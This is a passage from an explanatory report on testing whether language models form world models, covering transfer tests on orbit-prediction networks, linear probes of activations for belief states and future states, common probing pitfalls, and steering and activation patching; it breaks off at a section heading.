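F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the time points. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

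The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. The program returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple learner received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

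Vafa and colleagues' result is good evidence that the network wasn't using Newton's law, but weak evidence that it was using a different law for each sample. They describe the network as behaving as if it were, but a more cautious reading is that its predictions didn't follow any simple law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a program that has to find a formula for erratic numbers will probably find a different one whenever the numbers change.

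The comparison with the simple learner is also somewhat unfair. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its orbit, so the network couldn't have worked out that mass from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two correct forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be worked out from the orbits. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁ / exp(r), which correctly gets weaker with distance but is still wrong.

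An appendix describes a smaller test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt called the strengths "outcomes", without mentioning forces, and asked for the other 440.

A solver who recognised the values could have worked out the whole list from one of them, because the masses stay the same and only the distance changes. In the example prompt, the outcome is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The planet's squared distance from the sun is then about 728, and multiplying this by the outcome gives 0.0212. At the last position, the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212 / 657, or 0.0000323.

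Most of the models' predictions were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, since it is in any physics textbook, so they failed either to recognise that it applied or to calculate hundreds of values correctly. An evaluator could find out which by rerunning the test and telling the model that the outcomes are forces.

### A network that learned Kepler's ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They changed three things about that setup.

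The first was the way the network received numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. To an untrained network, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any two words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its tokens had an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, a network can't apply a law that depends on them. Using fewer bins helped, and feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoided the problem.

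With ordinary numbers, small errors built up when the network predicted a long path from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions during training so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than a network that used bins.

The third change was to let the network see only the last two positions, where it had previously seen up to 100. For short time steps, Newton's laws give approximately

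next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something like the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, as Kepler did. The table shows how accurately Liu and colleagues could read each kind of quantity from the activations.

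| Positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The two papers use different criteria. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network does when it learns a new task from a few examples. Liu and colleagues tested whether a probe can read the force from the activations, and they report no fine-tuning on a new task. A network could pass Liu's test and still fail Vafa's if it computes the force but doesn't use it when it learns a new task.

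In their reply, Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the first two changes were not enough to produce a Newtonian network and that the networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately. Training a network to predict as well as possible can therefore favour Kepler's solution over Newton's. They add that the evaluator has to know what to probe for, that their network doesn't output a law, and that they simplified the task by using one time interval instead of two.

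Another simplification, which may matter more, is that every sun in their data pulls equally strongly, while the suns' masses in the original data vary tenfold. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its sun is, so they would not be enough context for the original task.

Still, the reply shows that transformers can learn to represent force accurately, at least in a simple case. If a network's predictive skill doesn't carry over to a new task, an evaluator should check whether the network received the inputs in a usable form before concluding that it can't learn the underlying law.

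### When fine-tuning hides what a network knows

Fine-tuning changes the network that the evaluator is examining. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), a network learned seven kinds of geometry problem about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two of them. Its inputs identified the cities only by code numbers, but a recognisable world map formed in its activations. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on them using one kind of problem at a time.

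When Park fine-tuned the network on problems about angles, it could also use the new cities in the other kinds of problem, but when Park used distance problems, it could use the new cities only for distances. Mixing distance problems with another kind gave worse results than using the other kind alone. In networks that had learned the new cities partly through distances, the positions that Park read from the activations were nearly ten times less accurate. The network still had its map, but fine-tuning had stored the new cities outside it, so an evaluator who saw only the failed transfer could have wrongly concluded that the network had no map.

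Whether a skill carries over can also depend on luck. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 copies of a similar network that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. All did about equally well in that training. The researchers then taught each copy to calculate angles between cities, using problems in which all the cities were in the Americas or all were outside. On problems that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. The typical copy got 89% of the familiar kind of problem right, so testing on those alone would not have shown this variation.

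In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park fed each city's true coordinates into the network, which raised accuracy on the mixed problems from 17% to 90%. Shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. The network therefore needed an accurate map. Without one, ordinary fine-tuning tended to fit the familiar problems by distorting whatever map the network had. When the researchers limited how fast the activations could change, copies with poor maps mostly failed to learn even the familiar problems.

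These results suggest that an evaluator should test several copies of a network trained from different random starts, and repeat the test with a limit on how much fine-tuning can change the activations. If a network learns the new task only without the limit, it probably didn't get the answer from what it already knew. The results come from small networks and artificial tasks, but Yang and Park found some of the same effects in Pythia, a family of small language models. Training a weak copy to imitate a strong copy's activations in a late layer raised the weak copy's accuracy on two-step questions from 22% to 40%.

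### Guessing the right world model

The evaluator has to supply the inductive bias probe's list of states, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A low score shows only that the network doesn't extend examples according to those states. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses would do badly on a probe for Newton's forces, even though it had learned something real about orbits.

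An evaluator knows the right states for a board game but not for an election or a war. The evaluator can still try several candidates, as Vafa and colleagues did when they compared whole boards with lists of legal moves. If the network's predictions fit a simpler candidate better, this also suggests where the network will fail. But the right states may not be among the candidates, and the evaluator can't tell that from the scores.

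### Transfer tests for frontier models

The networks in the line, Othello and orbit experiments each learned from one kind of data. Frontier language models were trained on physics textbooks and accounts of how scientists reached their conclusions, so we can infer little about them from a small orbit network's failure. Outside researchers usually can't fine-tune frontier models freely, but they can let a model explore an unfamiliar world and then give it a new task there.

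Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, using 43 small grid worlds. A player first explored a world with no goal or score, then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, or plan a route to a target arrangement. The 517 human participants did much better than five leading models of the time.

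*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as invisible particles or forces that reverse over time. The models ran experiments, then submitted an explanation of the law and a program to predict new motions. The best models passed on both in about half of the 22 worlds, and mostly failed where something was hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't give the best explanations.

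Those models were told that they were looking for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated room and told them only that they should explore it. Most versions of the room had one altered physical law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. GPT-6 Astra identified the changed law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told Astra that the laws might differ and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. The percentages imply only 42 runs in each condition, so the improvement could be luck.

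A model with a low score on this test may still have understood something. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but another model, acting as judge, decided its experiments never fully supported its claims. Astra's reports were nearly always well supported but often left out part of the law, such as how an attraction depended on distance.

These exploration tests measure whether a model can work out a new world, not whether it already has a good model of a familiar one. To measure that, an evaluator could run the inductive bias probe through the prompt. Vafa and colleagues' definition allows for this, though they considered the full probe too expensive to run on commercial models.

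For the dockworkers' example, the evaluator could write short reports of similar disputes, each ending in one of three states: the talks are continuing, the talks have failed but nobody has voted, or the members have voted to strike. The reports should imply the state through events. For example, "The union walked out on Monday and returned on Tuesday" implies that the talks are continuing, much as "right, right, left" implies that the walker is at position 2. The evaluator would then give each state a random label, show the model a dozen labelled reports and ask it to label new ones. The evaluator would repeat this with new random labels.

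A model might treat the first two states alike because a strike can't begin immediately in either, which would resemble grouping Othello boards by their legal moves. This would affect its forecast, because the chance of a strike is 40% while the talks continue and 80% once they have failed.

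## Reading beliefs about future states from a model's activations

A test with random labels shows how a model groups situations, but only through the answers it gives. An evaluator who can run the model on their own computers can also look inside it. Suppose they want to know whether a model that reads about an epidemic keeps track of how many people can still catch the disease. They can train a linear probe, which tries to read that number from the activations and leaves the model itself unchanged:

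1. Simulate 1,000 towns and write a report on each that implies the number of uninfected people without stating it.
2. Have the model read each report, and save its activations at the last token in one layer. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Label each list with the true number of uninfected people from the simulation.
4. Fit the probe on 800 of the towns.
5. Use it to predict the number for the other 200.

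The probe is just a weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + c

Here ŷ is the estimate and a₁ to a₄₀₉₆ are the activations. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant c that make the squared errors small on the 800 towns. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether the outbreak has peaked, the evaluator turns the sum into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ŷ)). For numbers, the usual score is

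R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

Only the score on the other 200 towns measures how well the probe works. With 4,096 weights and 800 examples, a probe can match almost any set of labels exactly, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights and always test on new data. Related examples must also stay on the same side of the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question, because activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Here, all reports about one town should stay together. If the evaluator tries every layer, they should choose the best one using a third set of towns, or luck will inflate the score.

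### Belief states

Often nobody can know the true state from the evidence, and a good forecaster can only hold probabilities for each possible state. Such a set of probabilities is a belief state. Suppose the weather switches between a stormy pattern and a calm one, and each day's pattern has a 90% chance of lasting into the next day. It rains on 80% of stormy days and 30% of calm days. A forecaster who sees only the rain starts with even odds. After one wet day, the calculation goes:

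P(stormy today) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

P(stormy tomorrow) = 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682

P(wet tomorrow) = 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641

The order of the evidence matters. The chance of rain is 50% after a wet day followed by a dry one, but 55% after a dry day followed by a wet one. A rule that only counts wet days would give the same forecast in both cases.

With any number of states, the forecaster's new belief in state j after observing x is

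b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where b(i) is the old belief in state i, P(x, j | i) is the chance of observing x and moving to j from i, and P(x) is the overall chance of x.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues proposed that a network trained to predict the next token should represent these beliefs. They trained small transformers on sequences from processes with a few hidden states, calculated the ideal belief at every point, and trained a linear probe to predict that belief from the network's activations.

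One of the processes has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Because the same few updates apply repeatedly, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself. The probe recovered this fractal from the 64 activations in the last layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it remained when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the labels, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

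The fractal isn't the strongest evidence in the paper, because in this process different beliefs also lead to different next-token predictions. A network that represented only accurate next-token probabilities would therefore contain much of the pattern anyway. The weather example has the same weakness, since the chance of rain is always 0.3 plus half the probability assigned to the stormy pattern.

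A second process avoids this. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next token could discard the first bit at that point, but it would then be unable to predict the third. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the beliefs they decoded with the distances between the ideal beliefs, and they matched closely (R² of 0.95). Differences in next-token predictions explained the distances much less well (0.31). The comparison slightly favors the ideal beliefs because the probe was fitted to them, but the gap is large.

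So these networks kept information about the future beyond the next token. The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens. The researchers didn't test whether the networks calculate their beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

### From toy processes to language

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for beliefs in an existing language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the curve. A probe could identify which of nine possible averages the numbers had with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predictions shifted quickly but became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, just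 as a forecaster should be less certain for a while after noticing that the world has changed.

The high accuracy in the first layer suggests that much of the task requires only a rough average of the numbers in the prompt. In ordinary text, the hidden state is harder to infer and usually unknown, so researchers usually have no labels for the activations.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to the text. Google's Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, each tied to an unrelated feature of language. The hidden state was the active direction. At each token, it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average.

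Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on these documents alone, and fitted a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations, the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the ring and the probability of each word in each state. Two other new models served as comparisons.

| Forecaster | R² for the ideal belief | Correct state named |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the ring documents | 0.49 | 57.7% |
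| Model trained on documents where the state could jump to any other | 0.41 | 52% |
| Model trained on documents with no planted state | Low | Above chance |
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |

Guessing would name the correct state 12.5% of the time, so the first model had learned a good deal about a variable it was never given. But the second model did nearly as well without ever having seen the ring. Each state makes certain words slightly more likely, and after enough tokens these words are enough to identify the state. Only the difference of 0.08 in R² suggests that the first model also used the rule for how states follow one another. The difference disappeared on text before the first switch, where that rule doesn't help, so it is unlikely that the first model was simply better at inferring the state from the words.

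The probe left about half of the variation in the ideal beliefs unexplained. Jerpelea also didn't probe Gemma or any other existing language model. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to track a hidden variable in fairly natural text, but not that any model in use tracks the state of an epidemic or a labour dispute.

### The model's next words and the world's next state

In the number lists, the next token is also the next event, but in a forecast the two are different. A model's activations might represent what it is about to write, such as "the answer will be 40%", or a state of the world, such as "the talks have failed". Most studies of whether language models look ahead are about the model's own words or actions.

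In ordinary text, models seem to look only a short way ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the token that a model would write eight places later, and the probes did no better than a list of common tokens. In rhyming couplets, however, after a first line ending in "fright", a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line, about eight tokens away. The signal grew with model size in three model families, but only one model turned out to use it at the line break. Part of the signal may just be a record of the word "fright", which already narrows down the possible rhymes.

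*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained two models with 7 billion parameters on puzzles about restacking coloured blocks in six steps. A probe reading Llama-2's activations at the first step could predict the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, and it predicted nearer steps more accurately. With six colours, guessing would be right about a sixth of the time. But the test set had only about 80 puzzles, and 0.51 is the highest accuracy found, not an average.

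The bigger problem is that the test included only puzzles the model had solved, so the model's future move was always the correct one, which follows from the start and goal positions in the prompt. A probe could have decoded those positions and computed part of the plan itself.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has similar results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a navigation task. A probe predicted the next move 66% of the time and the next five moves in a row 7% of the time. Random guesses among four directions would get five in a row 0.1% of the time. But an agent heading for a goal often repeats the same move, so predicting that it will repeat its last move five times would be a stronger baseline than random guessing.

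Probes can also give inconclusive results. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained networks on sentences from an artificial grammar and tried to predict later tokens from the activations. Their probes clearly beat guessing only for the next token. When the probes predicted later activations instead, the errors were about the same at every distance. The researchers called the results inconclusive about long-range planning.

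They therefore used another method, which compresses the activations into a few hundred codes and measures how much information the codes from before an answer share with the codes during it. In the grammar task, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When networks had to find a path through a graph, the shared information stayed high for later steps and sometimes rose. The early codes also contained information about correct paths the network didn't take. On short paths, these codes shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a dead end, and on long paths 1.45 times as much.

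How far ahead a network looks therefore seems to depend on the task. But the method measures association, and the researchers say it isn't a direct measure of planning. The graph is in the prompt, so activations that merely store the graph will also contain information about paths through it.

To find out whether a probe detects the state of the world or the model's next words, an evaluator needs cases in which the two differ. In the dockworkers' dispute, the evaluator could collect reports in which the talks had failed but the model still answered 40%, as if they were continuing, instead of 80%. If the probe indicates "failed" in these cases, it is detecting the state of the dispute, which the model apparently did not use in its answer, whereas if it indicates "continuing", it may only be detecting the coming answer. The evaluator could also have the model read the report and then write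 about something unrelated, such as the port's history, so that its next words contain no forecast.

### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

If a model's activations distinguished events before its training cutoff from later ones, a probe could help detect remembered outcomes. Models do represent roughly when their own present is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In 1960 there", changed the year, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or a word like "will". Across 13 models, the year at which the past tense stopped being more likely was, on average, within about ten months of the training cutoff.

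In OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the activations encoded the distinction between past and future. No such direction appeared in an untrained network. But in early layers, the direction also responded to four-digit numbers that weren't years, so it partly tracks what a number looks like.

Telling a model that it is a different year changed the year it stated 94.6% of the time, but changed the tense only 1.7% of the time. This may partly explain why models follow instructions to ignore later events so poorly, because an instruction can change the date a model states without changing other mechanisms.

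A year is an easy cue, and forecasting questions don't always contain one. A more direct approach is to probe for whether the model knows the answer. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a probe read three models' activations before they began to answer factual questions. It separated facts the models knew from facts they never got right with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on the length of the question or the popularity of its subject reached at most 0.60. The test left out facts that a model got right only some of the time, which are probably the hardest to classify and would include outcomes the model only faintly remembers.

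Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for signs of recall in forecasts. They asked models prediction-market questions from 2022 and 2023 as of the day each market opened. They counted an answer as a real forecast if it matched the outcome traders favoured at the time, and as recall if it matched an outcome that traders had not favoured but that later happened. They then searched for features in the activations that differed between the two groups.

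The researchers discarded one of the top candidates for a recall feature in Gemma 3 27B, a feature for "dates like 2023", because it reflected the years in their questions. Of the five features they kept, only one affected the model's behaviour when amplified, and it was not a recall feature. Their way of sorting answers is also rough. A model can pick the traders' favourite from memory, and one that correctly disagrees with the traders may have forecast well.

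### When the probe does the forecasting

A successful probe may have computed the answer itself. This is especially likely when it is trained on actual outcomes. Suppose an evaluator trains a probe to predict which of 1,000 past labor disputes ended in a strike. The activations encode the industry, the pay offer and the union's history because the model has just read about them. The probe can combine these facts into a forecast even if the model never formed one.

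*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on its design. The paper uses stories in which people pick up objects and carry them between rooms. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B named an object's location correctly 42.0% of the time, while a more elaborate decoder reached 98.1% on the same activations. The decoder estimated where each person was and who was holding what, learned how these facts change from one sentence to the next, and applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. These steps make up most of the reasoning the task requires, so the decoder may have needed little from the model beyond a record of each sentence.

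The control is to fit the same probe to the raw input embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to tokens before its layers process them, and count only how much better the probe does on the activations. Varying the probe's size also helps show whether the probe is solving the task itself. In the navigation study, a two-layer probe did better than a four-layer one, which would be surprising if it were.

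### Memorised labels and misleading cues

A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. To check for this, the evaluator shuffles the labels and fits the probe again. The score on new data should then fall to chance, as it did in the study of known and unknown facts. If it doesn't, the test data probably overlap with the training data.

Shuffling every label separately misses one kind of memorisation. If several reports are about the same port, a probe may learn which label goes with that port. The evaluator can test for this by giving each port one random label, training a probe on reports with those labels, and checking whether it predicts the same labels on new reports about the same ports. If it does, the real test should use ports that were not in the probe's training data.

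Shuffled labels also help when an evaluator compares probes for different quantities. A probe can easily predict something that never changes, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out, so a small error may only mean that the target barely varies. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) therefore compares each probe's error with that of a control fitted to shuffled targets.

Shuffling doesn't help when a probe reads something that only correlates with the state. Earlier researchers had predicted the locations of cities and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's activations and taken this as a sign of a world model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. These vectors predicted coordinates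 with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. They contain nothing resembling a map or a timeline, but they do reflect the vocabulary about language, food and weather that places in the same region share.

Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly by placing cities in the right country and people in the right century. Both methods ordered items poorly within a country or a century. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't establish that a language model has a world model, but doesn't conclude that language models lack one.

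In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the problems for each kind were also laid out differently, and the layout explained the whole result.

The remedy is to test the probe on cases where the cue no longer indicates the state. An evaluator can fit the probe on some groups and test it on others, as Barenholtz did by holding out whole continents and periods. For the dockworkers, reports of failed talks probably have an angrier tone than reports of continuing ones, so the evaluator could write calm reports of failed talks and angry reports of continuing talks, and check whether the probe still identifies the state correctly.

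The present state is the most obvious cue that a probe of future states can use. Next week's number of infections is usually close to this week's, so a probe can predict it by reading the current number. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), a study of a model that controls robots, avoids this problem by probing for the difference between the present and future states. Comparing a model's forecasts with the status-quo rule, which predicts no change, serves the same purpose.

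### Several descriptions of one state

Sometimes a probe can read two different descriptions of the world equally well. In a town of 200, the number of uninfected people is 200 minus the number infected, so a linear probe that can read one can always read the other. Controls can't show which number the model represents unless the evaluator includes towns of different sizes. Belief states have the same problem. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same data, but expect networks to represent the simplest one.

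An evaluator should therefore list the rival descriptions and look for data on which they differ. The three-bit process provided such data for beliefs and next-token predictions. Even then, the expected structure can easily appear for the wrong reason. Jerpelea averaged the new model's activations for each of the eight planted states, and the averages formed a ring in the correct order. But just after a switch, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Those traces would bring the averages for neighbouring states closer together even in a model that had not learned how the states were arranged.

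When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A more targeted search found a circle that accounted for 38% of the differences between the states. The true order fitted this circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the two comparison models, the true order did not stand out. The model probably represented the ring, but the first picture was not good evidence of it.

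### What a probe can miss

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. In the process with the three bits, Shai and colleagues couldn't read the beliefs from any single layer, but could read them from all the layers together. An evaluator who probed each layer separately would have concluded that the network had no such beliefs. They also mention a hand-built network that solves the same task perfectly but doesn't store its beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read.

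Activations can also encode information along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe trained to distinguish an average of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on values further from those, so they needed several probes, each for a different part of the range. An evaluator who tested only one probe on distant values might have mistaken the probe's failure for a failure of the model.

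More flexible probes find more of this hidden information, but they are also more able to work out the answer themselves, which makes it even more important to compare their results with those from raw input. *ParaScopes* (2025), which decodes the equivalent of at least five tokens of future text from small models, warns that a probe can miss information the model has or infer information the model has not computed.

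The evaluator can get some idea of what a probe is missing by asking the model directly. The linear probe in Liu's experiment read the activations at the end of each sentence and was usually wrong about where the football was. But a model doesn't need to update the football's location after every sentence. It could go back through the story and work out the location when asked. If the model correctly answers where the football is, the probe was reading activations in the wrong place or testing for the wrong form of representation.

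## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information in a model's activations that doesn't affect the model's answer. If a report on an epidemic names the town's mayor, a probe could probably recover the name, but the forecast shouldn't depend on it. Similarly, a probe may be able to predict what a model will write later even if the model isn't planning ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan them because it only has to add two each time.

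To find out whether a model uses some information, an evaluator has to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues. They used a probe to find the direction in the activations that encoded a feature, removed that direction and measured how much the model's performance changed. They found that the model didn't necessarily need a feature just because it was easy to read. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a similar removal to test whether a model can still distinguish "does X cause Y?" from "does Y cause X?".

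### Changing one quantity inside the model

In the town of 200, 119 people are still uninfected after week four, and the contagion model predicts a total of 136 infections next week. Suppose a probe can read the number of uninfected people from a language model's activations. The evaluator could test whether the forecast depends on it as follows:

1. Predict the effect. Halving the number of uninfected people should lower the forecast from 136 to about 108. It shouldn't change the model's answer about how many people have been infected so far.
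2. Write reports on two groups of towns with equal numbers of infections. In the second group, only half as many people can still catch the disease, because of a vaccine in some towns and earlier immunity in others.
3. Average the model's activations over each group and subtract the first average from the second. The result is a direction, v.
4. Add v to the activations while the model reads the original report, and ask for the forecast.
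5. Repeat with random directions of the same length.
6. Ask about unrelated things, such as next week's temperature, to check for side effects.

This technique is called steering. In symbols, it replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the subtraction of averages in more detail, and some researchers use a probe's weights as v instead. A single strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, as *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes, so the evaluator should try several.

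If the forecast falls to about 108 with v and stays near 136 with the random directions, the model probably uses the number of uninfected people. But if the temperature forecast falls too, v may just make the model give lower numbers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) warns that steering one behaviour may unintentionally change many others.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these problems in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story a model was writing, such as a change in a relationship. When they steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction, the share of relationship events rose by 17 percentage points, and when they reversed the direction, it fell by 24. Steering along a random direction of the same length also lowered the share, so part of that fall was probably due to disruption.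 The shares of other kinds of event changed too. Doubling the steering strength increased the effects, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards relationship events then contained no events at all. In Gemma-4-31B, whose activations predicted coming events best, steering in either direction reduced relationship events and much of the text broke down.

The other main technique, activation patching, replaces activations with ones from another run. For the dockworkers' dispute, the evaluator would have the model read a report in which the talks have failed and save its activations at one layer and token. The evaluator would then insert them while the model reads a matching report in which the talks are continuing. If the saved activations encode the state of the talks and the model uses that information, the forecast should rise from 40% towards 80%. These activations come from a real text, so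 they are less likely than an added vector to put the model in an unnatural state. But they contain everything the model has stored at that point, so the two reports should differ only in whether the talks have failed.

### What the probe relies on and what the model relies on

Examining a probe's weights without intervening on the model can mislead an evaluator. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions, and studied a published probe for truthfulness. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as a combination of a few features. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly a small change in it affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

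Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only in the probe's list changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the removal hadn't simply broken it.

Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the first group for its effect on the answers. When they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12% and 8.5%. So the features that only the probe ranked highly did affect the answers, but less than their ranking suggested.

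### Games with hidden facts

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied probes and steering to something closer to forecasting, namely what other players are hiding and what they will do. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three games:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
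- In a variant of poker, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among those who haven't folded wins.
- In The Chameleon, four players take turns giving one-word clues about a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to blend in.

The researchers looked for five hidden facts in the models' activations and separately asked the models about the same facts in words. The facts were the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (the pair of strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning alone), an opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the chameleon. For every fact except the secret word, the researchers fitted linear probes to the activations just before the model chose its action, and these probes were more accurate than the models' own statements. For the secret word, they instead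 measured how closely the activations matched the model's representation of each possible word, which was no more accurate than asking the model.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes. The matrix-game probes learned from about 2,600 games labelled with the right answers, while the models answered without any examples.

In a further experiment, the prompt described two types of opponent, and the probe had to identify which type the model was facing. When the types differed only in how often they chose A, the probes for the larger models were more than 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the model had to derive each type's strategy from a table of points, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. Accuracy declined in the same way with a more flexible probe, so the decline didn't happen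 because the original probe was linear. But the three versions differ in more than the number of reasoning steps, so the extra steps may not account for the whole drop.

Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the probes could have computed the answers themselves, by giving a linear predictor the past moves and the table of points instead of the activations. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves, but was near chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type. The models had apparently done some of the computation needed for those two.

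The beliefs became less responsive to new evidence as the games went on. Suppose one type of opponent chooses A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each choice of A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63 / 0.28, or 2.25. Early in the matrix games, the beliefs that the probe read from Llama's activations changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the matrix games and the third turn of the other two. The models' stated beliefs also drifted from Bayes' rule. A forecaster with this weakness would respond well to the first few news reports about a dispute and too little to later ones.

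### From beliefs to moves

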